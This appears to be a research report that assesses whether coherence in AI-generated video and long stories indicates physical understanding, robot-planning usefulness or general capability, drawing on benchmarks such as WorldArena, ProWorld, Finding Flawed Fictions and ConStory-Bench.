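A test on a real robot gives stronger evidence that human approval of a generated video doesn't ensure that a robot can act on it. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall video score that correlated with human preference at more than 0.93. The team then turned the videos into robot commands using an inverse dynamics model, which infers the movement between successive frames. Most of the video models had a success rate of around 0%. The exception was WoW, which several of the same researchers had developed, at 40.74%. Some failures may have come from the inverse dynamics model, which was trained only on real footage and could misinterpret a generated arm that looked fine to a person.

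### Testing robot policies inside a generated world

Robot developers can also use a video model to test a policy rather than to help it plan. The policy receives a generated picture and chooses an action, the video model generates the result, and the policy uses that result to choose its next action. At the end, a person or a judge model decides whether the robot has completed the task. Developers want this because testing on real robots is slow. One earlier project needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials.

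This use requires much more coherence than the planning loop in *World-in-World*, where a new camera image corrected the model every few steps. Here the only real image is the first one, so drift in a long rollout can change the outcome. If a generated cup slides a centimetre each time the arm moves, the policy may eventually miss a cup that a real robot would have picked up.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied what makes a video model good at this job. Their abstract concludes that consistency over a long horizon, with the video following the robot's actions, matters more than short-term realism. They collected 324,000 generated segments from entries to a public competition and joined them into episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each. Human annotators compared each episode with a real one and gave it a score from 0 to 3, which works out as

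score = 2 × (correct outcome) + (good visual quality)

with each term in brackets equal to 1 or 0. A video that correctly shows the robot failing gets at least 2 points, while a beautiful video that wrongly shows it succeeding gets 1.

The correlations between this score and the automatic measures don't fit the abstract very well. As a group, measures of visual fidelity correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.78, followed by measures of geometry at 0.71. Part of the correlation with visual fidelity is built in, since annotators could award one of the three points for visual quality. Correlating the measures with the outcome alone would be a fairer test.

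The results for individual measures are more informative about coherence. Subject consistency, which checks whether the main objects keep their appearance, had the highest correlation, at 0.88. Background consistency had a correlation of −0.45, so the two consistency measures favoured different models. Ma and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to frozen videos, which also raised scores in some of the earlier tests. The background measure was supposed to penalise videos with little movement, but the penalty apparently wasn't strong enough.

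The case for a long horizon relies on a separate test that compared 40-second rollouts with real footage. Several general video models began well and then lost track of objects or the camera's position. A version of Wan 2.1 with added memory stayed much closer to the real footage throughout. But it was already far ahead in the first 8 seconds, when memory should matter least, so something else probably helped too. The test also measured similarity to real footage, not whether the model correctly predicted the robot's success. The claim about long horizons is reasonable, but these experiments support it only indirectly.

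The evidence on following actions is better because the team compared versions of the same small model. Without any action input, the model scored 0.158 for the accuracy of the arm's path and 0.557 for subject consistency. When the team supplied the actions as a separate stream, path accuracy hardly changed and subject consistency fell to 0.357. Drawing the planned position of the robot's hand as a map aligned with the picture raised both scores, to 0.353 and 0.860.

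### Matching real success rates

ProWorld has the strongest results so far for testing policies in generated video. It predicts several camera views and the robot's joint positions, and returns both to the policy. Wang and colleagues compared success rates in generated video with real success rates for three policies on four tasks, which gave 12 pairs. The correlation was 0.95 for ProWorld, 0.67 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World, a model built for robots.

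With 12 pairs, the 95% interval for ProWorld runs from about 0.83 to 0.99, entirely above the interval for Ctrl-World (−0.30 to 0.76). ProWorld's correlation is also much firmer than the one for planning in WorldArena. However, the pairs aren't fully independent, because they share tasks and policies. If some tasks are hard for every policy, a video model can get a high correlation by identifying those tasks, even if it can't correctly rank the policies on any given task.

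A high correlation can also hide a systematic error. Generated worlds tend to overstate how well robots perform, partly because most training footage shows success. For example, a robot may close its fingers beside a banana, and the video may still show the banana rising with the hand. This video could pass a temporal consistency check even though the robot never gripped the banana.

To reduce such errors, the team trained ProWorld on simulated failures. The correlation was already 0.93 without them and rose only to 0.95, but the success rates became more accurate. Before this training, the line that best fitted the results was

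generated rate = 0.76 × real rate + 18.41

and afterwards it was

generated rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.53

with all rates in percent. For a policy that really succeeds 20% of the time, the first line gives 33.6% and the second gives 26.9%. The generated world is still too kind to weak policies, but less so. For a developer who wants to know whether a robot is ready to use, this improvement matters more than the small rise in correlation.

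These studies suggest that some kinds of coherence are much more useful for planning robot actions than others. The video must keep each object's identity consistent while the robot handles it and show the right effect of each action, including no effect when the hand misses. A steady background and attractive frames help little if the video doesn't reflect the robot's actions. A few steps of coherence may be enough for a robot that keeps observing the real world, but testing a policy entirely in a generated world requires coherence for the whole task.

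### Whether the ability transfers to other robots and tasks

Before the test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ProWorld on recordings of the same real robot doing the same tasks. Its correlation of 0.95 therefore shows how well a video model can learn a particular setting, but is little evidence of how it would do with an unfamiliar robot. Some of the two competing models' lower scores would also be explained if they didn't receive equivalent training. A second study covered two policies on six harder tasks, such as tying a knot. ProWorld's success rates again followed the real ones, but the team had fine-tuned it for those tasks too.

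WorldArena's results on the robot arm's path also suggest that training on the right domain matters. Google's Veo 3.1, which people rated among the best of the 14 models, scored 0.123 for following the correct path. CogVideoX, an older open model for general video, scored 0.353, likely because researchers can fine-tune an open model, but not Veo, on the robot's own data. The comparison therefore shows how much a model can gain from a few thousand relevant clips, not that CogVideoX knows more about the world.

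Whether general footage helps a model predict a robot's actions is less clear. Ma and colleagues report that adding ordinary videos of physical events to their robot data gave the best overall result. But most of the improvement came from a measure of pixel stability, which they elsewhere consider misleading. On the six measures they kept for their final comparison, the average was slightly lower with the extra videos (0.612) than with robot data alone (0.619).

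*WorldArena 2.0* tested six video models as planners in two simulators and on a real two-armed robot. The table shows success rates, averaged over two tasks for RoboTwin and for the real robot.

| Model | RoboTwin simulator | LIBERO simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesserAct | 18% | 38% | 15% |
| Wan 2.2 | 16% | 24% | 5% |
| Genie Envisioner | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| GigaWorld | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
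| CogVideoX | 12% | 2% | 25% |
| Vidar | 10.5% | 14% | 20% |

Across six models, success in RoboTwin correlates at about 0.74 with success in LIBERO but at about −0.30 with success on the real robot. That is too few models to rely on either correlation, and each physical test had only 10 to 20 trials. The real robot also had different tasks, pouring water and wiping a table. Still, these results provide no evidence of a general planning ability that carries over from simulation to reality.

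Robot policies can gain some useful knowledge by practising inside a video model. Jin and colleagues adapted seven video models to the RoboTwin simulator and trained robot policies inside them. On a bell-ringing task, success in RoboTwin rose from 43.75% to as much as 75.00%, compared with 87.30% for a policy trained in RoboTwin itself. On a real robot lifting a bottle, policies trained inside two of the video models completed 25% and 30% of the steps on average, up from 10%.

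The navigation results are the best evidence for a more general ability. The large version of Wan2.2, trained on ordinary video with no extra training on robot actions, raised navigation success from 35.42% to 43.05%. Applying what it learned from video to a robot's choice of route counts as some world understanding. In manipulation, however, none of the five video models without extra training beat the policy on its own. For now, training on general video seems to help robots choose where to go much more than it helps them handle objects.

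## What models can recognise compared with what they can generate

Someone who writes a consistent story about three friends building a house can normally answer simple questions about it. If the same were true of AI models, a coherent story or video would be good evidence that the model can also recognise whether something is consistent. But experiments have found that some models write well about things and then answer questions about them incorrectly. In some video generators, internal activity differs between possible and impossible events, even though video generators often show impossible ones.

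### The Generative AI Paradox

The first gap got its name from West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, who tested the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People can usually recognise a good summary before they can write one. West and colleagues proposed that models are different, because their training rewards them for reproducing expert writing whether or not they understand it. Their hypothesis is that on a given task,

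if *g*(human) = *g*(model), then *u*(human) − *u*(model) > *ε*

where *g* is a score for generating answers, *u* is a score for understanding them, and *ε* is a margin large enough to matter. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable replies 90% of the time. If the person then picks the correct reply from a list 95% of the time and the model only 75%, the gap is 20 points.

One test of understanding turned each writing task into a multiple-choice question. On 10 of the 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them, and on 7 of those datasets both models did. The models struggled most when the wrong options contained only subtle mistakes. In a summarisation task, GPT-4 always chose the correct summary when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in small ways.

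In the other test, models answered questions about their own output. GPT-4 wrote the story about the three friends, in which they spent years sketching designs for their house. It then answered that they had sketched only one design.

The image experiments are less useful here because one system, Midjourney, drew the pictures and other models had to recognise what was in them. In the text experiments, West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people could answer questions about their own writing. Raters often preferred GPT-4's answers for their length and elegance, which may have contributed to its lead in writing.

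Later studies found similar gaps in newer models. The seven language models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply the concepts they had just defined. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested nine models on questions they could answer in either text or images, and found a persistent gap between the two kinds of answer. Testing both abilities in the same model avoids the problem with the Midjourney comparison, but a gap alone doesn't show that generation is always stronger than understanding.

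GPT-4 is several generations old, and none of these tests shows how often a leading model of late 2026 would misread its own story. Recognising bad physics was still hard for some fairly recent models, and the best one tested in *Principia* judged only 67% of clips correctly.

### Reading physics from inside a video generator

Most video generators can't answer questions, so researchers have to look inside them to find out what they recognise. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) did this with linear probes on small versions of Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video.

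A linear probe can only multiply a network's internal values by fixed weights and add them up. For each layer of Wan, the researchers averaged the activity over the whole clip, which gave 1,536 numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₁₅₃₆. The probe in effect calculates

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₁₅₃₆*h*₁₅₃₆ + *b*

and labels the clip plausible if *s* is above 0. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* but leaves the generator unchanged. A more powerful probe might work out the answer for itself from raw information. A linear probe succeeds only if the network's activity already separates the two kinds of clip fairly cleanly.

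The clips came from IntPhys and InfLevel, two benchmarks that borrow a method from research on infants. Each pair shows a possible and an impossible event under the same conditions. In some pairs, an object passes behind a screen and is either still there or gone when the screen moves away. Other impossible clips show objects changing shape while hidden or passing through each other. Because the two clips in a pair look similar, the probe can learn little from appearance alone. The researchers trained the probes on 60% of the clips and tested them on the rest, one clip at a time, so guessing would be right in half the cases.

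A generator normally starts from noise and has no internal state for a video that someone else filmed. Esmati and colleagues therefore ran the generation process backwards, taking the clip towards noise in 100 small steps, and recorded the model's internal activity halfway through.

Probes on Wan averaged 81.27%, compared with 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2. All three generators scored higher than every model in the comparison from V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels. A separate network compresses each clip before a generator processes it, and probes on the compressed clips did no better than chance, so the signal must arise inside the generator. These results count against the idea that a model has to predict abstract descriptions, as V-JEPA does, to represent anything about physics.

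The researchers also used probes to recover the starting position and speed of a simulated ball, with *R*² values between 0.88 and 1.00 for the generators. That is weaker evidence of physical knowledge, because both quantities are visible in the clip.

### Why the lead over V-JEPA is fragile

On IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, Esmati and colleagues' probes scored only about 55% to 68% for every model, and the generators no longer outperformed the other models. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports a similar 58% for a large V-JEPA 2 model. Linear probes on the same model classified clips into four visual styles with about 98% accuracy, so the low physics score doesn't mean the probes were failing in general.

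The ranking also depends on the type of probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared linear probes with attentive probes, which are small networks that can combine information from different moments in a clip. They used IntPhys 2 and MVP, a set of closely matched video pairs. Each IntPhys 2 scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a model passes only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones. Random scores would pass one scene in six. In MVP, a model must label both videos in a pair correctly, and random guessing would pass one pair in four.

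| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video (generator) | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

The generator did slightly better than the other three models on both IntPhys 2 and MVP with linear probes, but did worst on both with attentive probes. The IntPhys 2 results come from only 51 test scenes and varied a lot between training runs, but the MVP results come from 989 pairs. So probes can extract information about physical plausibility from generators, but these studies don't establish that generators contain more of it than V-JEPA.

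### Whether a model uses what a probe can read

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) explains that linear probes measure what a fixed readout can decode, not what the model uses. This is the main reason to be cautious about the 81% figure.

Esmati and colleagues looked for a causal link by adding noise to one layer at a time while the model generated a video, then measuring how much their probes' plausibility scores fell. In Wan, noise had the most effect in the first nine layers, although plausibility was easiest to read around layer 22. They suggest that the model establishes physical structure early, but that this structure becomes readable only later. However, noise in an early layer can disrupt almost anything computed after it, so this test doesn't isolate physics. A better test would alter only the plausibility signal and check whether the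 video changes to match, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's encoded position.

The clearest example of unused information comes from V-JEPA 2 itself. Its encoder describes the visible video, and its predictor fills in the missing parts of that description. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, rendered scenes in which a ball disappears from view. They compared the model's prediction for the hidden region with the encoder's descriptions of two versions of that region, one with the ball and one without:

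*e* = (distance to "absent" − distance to "present") / distance between the two

A positive *e* means the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. For one version of V-JEPA 2 and a moving ball, *e* averaged +0.014 just after the ball disappeared and −0.030 about a quarter of a second later. The share of scenes in which *e* was positive fell from 92% to 0%. In scenes that had never contained a ball, *e* was lower still, at −0.094, so a trace of the ball remained in the later predictions.

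In another test, a box closed over the ball. For the next 3.5 seconds, a probe on the encoder classified whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy. The model's prediction didn't use this information. The same probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after that.

These were simple rendered scenes, and one version of V-JEPA 2 remembered a moving ball for 1.1 seconds when the researchers also hid most of the rest of the picture. The failure is also fairly easy to fix. After 3,000 training steps on scenes with boxes, the predictor favoured the ball every time, and its score on the original IntPhys benchmark rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. But training on scenes without boxes also raised the IntPhys score, so a high score isn't good evidence that a model remembers hidden objects.

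Outside software can still use information that a generator does not use. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* describes work by Kneifl and colleagues that uses probes to discard implausible videos before they are finished. This is feasible if a video's main events take shape early, as the routes did in the maze experiments.

### Finding plot holes in stories

For text, researchers can simply ask a model whether a story makes sense. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a test from human-written fairy tales, myths and other short stories. Suppose the first act of a story establishes that a knight can't swim. The plot hole is made in these steps:

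1. A language model divides the story into three acts and lists the facts established in the first.
2. It picks a fact that matters to the plot but isn't essential to it, such as the knight being unable to swim.
3. A model rewrites the story as if the opposite were true, so the knight now escapes across a river.
4. Software joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A model that knows which lines changed checks for a contradiction, and at least three people then check the result.

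About 70% of the stories passed the human check. The final test has 207 flawed stories and 207 original ones, averaging 731 words. A longer version has 200 fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words.

The table shows how often each reader correctly judged whether a story had a plot hole. The location score also requires the reader to identify at least one sentence on each side of the contradiction.

| Reader | Short stories | Short, with location | Long stories | Long, with location |
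|---|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 76% | 68% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73% | 66% | 54% | 37% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| Always answering "no plot hole" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the nine students, who read a sample of 50 stories. On long stories, only o1 did better than the last row on both measures, and it was only slightly better at locating the errors. Ahuja and colleagues also found that the students mostly overlooked details, while models tended to report errors that weren't there, for example when a character was bluffing or a fairy tale contained magic.

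Extra reasoning helped some models but not others. Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on short stories from 66% to 73%. When reasoning effort went from low to high, o1's accuracy fell from 71% to 69%. With the same change, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 55% to 63%, but its location score fell from 52% to 47%. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong suspicion and kept building on it.

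### Plot holes in stories that models write

Ahuja and colleagues then used their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check, on text that other models had written. The detector flagged errors in 31% of a set of original fairy tales and in at least 45% of the models' summaries of them. In one summary, a dragon begins a year-long sleep and then chases the prince, because the model left out the part where his brothers wake him. The detector also flagged errors in 14% of the original short stories and in between 27% and 53% of the modern retellings, depending on which model wrote them.

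Some of these reports are false alarms, so the increases are more informative than the rates themselves. The retellings also allow a rough comparison of writing and detection. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini were almost equally poor at finding plot holes, with 57% and 53% accuracy, but the detector flagged 27% of Haiku's retellings and 53% of GPT-4o-mini's. The models therefore differed much more in writing than in detection. However, two models are too few for a general conclusion, and the detector came from the same company as Haiku.

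Training can greatly improve detection. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, rewarded a small Qwen2.5 model for correct answers on some of the short stories. On about 62 stories it hadn't seen, its accuracy rose from 57% to 89%, well above any model's score in the original study. With so few stories, the 95% interval for the 89% figure is roughly 78% to 94%, but the improvement is too large to be luck.

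The model may already have had most of the ability and just needed practice at this task. If so, the low scores in the original study understate what models know about stories. Another possible explanation is that the model learned a shortcut. Every flawed story contains passages that a language model rewrote, while the sound stories are entirely human, so the model could identify the flawed ones from traces of the rewriting. One version of the trained model reached 85% while writing only about eight tokens per answer, which leaves little room for explicit reasoning about the plot. Testing the trained model on plot holes that human authors made by accident would help distinguish the two explanations.

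Few studies test the same current model on both recognition and generation. For example, Li and colleagues found very few contradictions in GPT-5's long stories on ConStory-Bench, but they didn't test how well GPT-5 finds contradictions in other stories.

### Which results support which direction

The text experiments by West and colleagues are the best evidence that output can overstate what a model understands, because GPT-4 wrote good answers and then failed questions about the same material. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* supports the same conclusion, reporting that models correctly defined concepts they couldn't apply. These results count against the strong claim that coherence requires understanding, at least for the older models tested.

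The hidden-ball result from V-JEPA 2 is the best evidence that a model can represent more than its output shows. The probes of video generators suggest the same but are less conclusive, because Esmati and colleagues didn't measure how often Wan breaks the same rules when it generates such events. An incoherent video is therefore weak evidence that the generator doesn't represent the physics involved. But by this report's definition, understanding also requires that the model can use the information it represents, so information that only a probe can read doesn't yet count.

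## Using coherence scores to rank general capability

Even if coherence doesn't prove understanding, a coherence score could help a forecaster, or a company choosing a model, to rank systems if the more coherent of two systems is usually the more capable one. For language models, we can check this weak form of the claim against a separate measure.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

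Psychologists see a similar pattern in people's test results and often explain it with a general factor, one underlying ability that contributes to every test. Suppose such a factor explained all the agreement between benchmarks, and each benchmark depended on it equally. The correlation between two benchmarks would then be the square of each one's correlation with the factor, so a correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks would mean that a typical benchmark correlates at about 0.85 (√0.73) with general capability. A coherence score should correlate about as strongly if it is as good an indicator as an ordinary benchmark.

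The factor could reflect training resources rather than a single skill inside the model. Newer models tend to be trained with more computing power and better data, which would raise many scores at once even if the skills were unrelated. The resulting correlation is fine for ranking models, but it can weaken when a developer trains a model for one skill in particular.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

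Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before the best models score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many of them into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it borrows from item response theory, which educators developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

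where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability. If *D* is 140 and *α* is 0.2, a model with an ECI of 130 should score 12%, one with 140 should score 50%, and one with 150 should score 88%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known results together.

In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 1% on a mock maths olympiad qualifier. GPT-5 scored 91% on the qualifier. Scores from models that took both tests link the tests, so the index can compare GPT-5 with models too weak for the qualifier to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses no information about time or computing power, so newer models don't rank higher just because they are newer.

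The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can optimise for well-known tests, and a specialised model may get a low ECI despite performing very well in its specialty.

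### Comparing the index with story consistency

ConStory-Bench, which counts contradictions in long stories, allows a rough comparison between coherence and general capability. Nine models in the main results of Li and colleagues also have an ECI value in Epoch AI's data from mid-2026. In the table, *d* is the difference between a model's ConStory-Bench rank and its ECI rank.

| Model | ECI | ECI rank | Errors per 10,000 words | Consistency rank | *d*² | Average words |
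|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 1 | 0.113 | 1 | 0 | 9,050 |
| Grok 4 | 147.10 | 2 | 0.670 | 7 | 25 | 2,765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.85 | 3 | 0.520 | 3 | 0 | 8,929 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.17 | 4 | 0.305 | 2 | 4 | 5,584 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.95 | 5 | 0.559 | 6 | 1 | 5,424 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 144.94 | 6 | 0.541 | 5 | 1 | 3,724 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 141.04 | 7 | 1.300 | 9 | 4 | 3,227 |
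| GLM-4.6 | 140.96 | 8 | 0.528 | 4 | 16 | 4,949 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.25 | 9 | 0.711 | 8 | 1 | 1,241 |

The squared differences add up to 52, so Spearman's rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × 52 / (9 × (9² − 1)) = 0.57

With nine models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.16 to 0.89, which includes both zero and the 0.85 correlation of a typical benchmark. Leaving out GPT-5 lowers the correlation to 0.38, and leaving out Grok 4 raises it to 0.76.

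The index also adds some noise. Five of the nine models have an ECI between 144.9 and 147.1, and each score is uncertain by several points, so their order could easily be different.

Five more models can be matched using the detailed results in the paper's appendix, although the version is unclear for four of them. If those four are the June 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original releases of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the correlation across 14 models is 0.67, with an interval from about 0.22 to 0.89. Other choices of version give correlations between 0.55 and 0.75. This is reasonable evidence that more capable models make fewer detected errors per word.

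### How story length changes the result

Story length predicts consistency better than the ECI does. Among the nine models, those that wrote longer stories made fewer errors per 10,000 words, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Length also correlates with the ECI, at 0.60. A partial correlation estimates how much of the link between the ECI and consistency remains after allowing for length:

(0.567 − 0.600 × 0.883) / √((1 − 0.600²)(1 − 0.883²)) ≈ 0.10

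So almost nothing remains. With all 14 models, the figure is 0.32, but its interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.74.

The scoring may favour long stories, because the judge may miss more of the errors in a longer text.

But adjusting for length can also remove a real difference in ability. The prompts asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words, so a model that writes 1,241 words has failed part of the task. If more capable models follow that instruction better, length is partly a measure of capability, and 0.10 is too low.

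Other ways of handling length give different answers again. Ranking the nine models by errors per story, with no adjustment for length, gives a correlation of −0.10 with the ECI. Li and colleagues also have a second score, which ranks the models' stories for each prompt by

*Q* = words / (1 + errors)

*Q* is meant to reward models that write long stories with few errors. Since most stories have no detected errors, *Q* is usually the word count. The nine models' average rankings on *Q* follow the same order as their average story lengths.

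Comparing models that write stories of similar length is fairer. In the appendix, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 5,091 words and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,504. Their error rates are almost identical, at 0.302 and 0.305, although Pro's ECI is three to six points higher, depending on the version of Flash. In the *ConWriter* tests with stories of at least 12,000 words, GPT-5.4-nano made about two detected errors to GPT-5's five, despite an ECI of 146.54 against 150, but a difference that small could be chance. Neither comparison suggests that consistency can separate models a few ECI points apart.

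### Many capable systems generate no video

A simpler objection to ranking AI systems by video coherence is that some of the best ones don't make video. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the ECI. Anthropic's Claude models write text and code, so they would get no score. OpenAI has made video generators, but it developed Sora separately from its GPT models.

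The companies that lead in video often differ from those that lead in language models. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3 did best in two of the tests of physical laws. MiniMax also makes language models, but its highest ECI value in Epoch AI's mid-2026 data was 147.22, for MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 161.29 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161.00 for Claude Fable 5. A company evidently didn't need a leading language model to be near the top in video.

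Google is a partial exception because it makes leading systems of both kinds. But Genie 4 gets help from Gemini, so a coherent session doesn't show how capable the video model is by itself.

Because of this objection, video coherence can't be used to rank all AI systems. It could still rank video generators against each other, but there is no equivalent of the ECI to check that ranking against, and WorldArena compared video scores with robot planning for only six models. A model that both writes text and generates video would make a better test, especially if its developer released several versions.

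### Arguments for using coherence

A tester can invent a new prompt for every long story, which makes memorisation less of a problem than with a fixed set of questions whose answers may end up in the training data. But a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar prompts, and the model can reuse familiar plots without copying any particular story.

Long outputs also reveal rare errors. Suppose one model averages one error per 1,000 passages of 100 words, and another averages two. On a single passage, they succeed 99.9% and 99.8% of the time, which is hard to tell apart. Over a 100,000-word novel, their chances of making no errors are about 37% and 14%. But a tester could get much the same information by counting errors in 1,000 separate passages. A novel is a better test only when the errors depend on distance, as when chapter 30 contradicts chapter 2.

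A third advantage is that testers can keep making the task longer. When the best models stop making errors in 4,000 words, a tester can ask for 100,000. Judging then becomes harder, because the judge may miss contradictions in a text of that length.

### Arguments against, and how far they can be answered

Scaffolds are the most obvious problem, because they can make a story more consistent without any change to the model. Testers can give every model the same scaffold, or none. A buyer may prefer to test each finished product with its own scaffold, since that is what they will use, but that ranks products rather than models.

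Judge errors matter less than they might seem to, at least for ranking. If a judge finds 55% of every model's errors, the scores are all too low but the order is correct. False alarms do more damage. Suppose two models really make 0.2 and 0.4 errors per 10,000 words, and the judge adds 0.3 false alarms to each. Their scores are

0.55 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.41 and 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.52

One model makes twice as many errors as the other, but its score is only 27% higher. As models improve, false alarms make up more of the score, so small differences between the best models become harder to detect. The ranking can also be wrong if the judge misses more errors in one model's writing than in another's. Planting known errors in each model's stories would help measure how often the judge misses them.

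Developers can also train for the score. LongWriter-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically for long writing, made 0.669 errors per 10,000 words in Li and colleagues' results. This matches Grok 4's rate, and LongWriter-Zero's stories were nearly five times as long. That is an achievement in writing, but it is no reason to think that LongWriter-Zero matches Grok 4 at mathematics or programming. Secret prompts and a changing set of judges make it harder to train for the score. A sudden rise in coherence without any improvement on other benchmarks would also be a warning sign of it.

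Cautious writing is harder to deal with, because a model can avoid contradictions by writing stories in which little happens. Scoring richness separately, as Chen and colleagues did, identifies dull stories but produces two rankings instead of one.

Even without these problems, a coherence score would help rank general capability only if it measured something that the ECI doesn't. Testers could check whether, among models with the same ECI, the more coherent ones do better on long projects, such as building a large program. None of the story studies has done this. Without such a result, ordinary benchmarks are a cheaper way to rank language models, and a coherence score is mainly useful to people who want long stories.

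### Novels and films as forecasting milestones

Forecasters used novels as milestones before language models could write them. In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list. The median answer was 2049. The researchers expected AI to drive trucks by 2027 and work in retail by 2031, and gave it a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by about 2061. They therefore expected AI to be able to do many ordinary jobs before it could write a bestseller.

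The forecasts for writing now look too slow. The same researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but language models could do that by 2023. Systems with scaffolds now write 100,000-word stories, which are as long as a novel but contain contradictions and fall short of a novel's quality. The bestseller list is also an awkward test of length or quality because it measures sales, which can depend on publicity and on whether readers avoid AI writing.

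Films have been used in a similar way. The blogger Scott Alexander opened a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether AI will be able to make a full, high-quality film from a prompt in 2028. His example was a two-hour crossover between *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The question is still open, and even the longest rollouts in the tests of generated worlds lasted only minutes. A film that people edit together from generated clips wouldn't settle the question, since the editors would supply much of its coherence.

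In late 2024, Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, bet the AI critic Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help, following the plot of a new film or novel, writing legal briefs and making major scientific discoveries. Because the list tests comprehension and other kinds of work separately, a coherent novel would count as one success out of ten and could not substitute for the other tasks.
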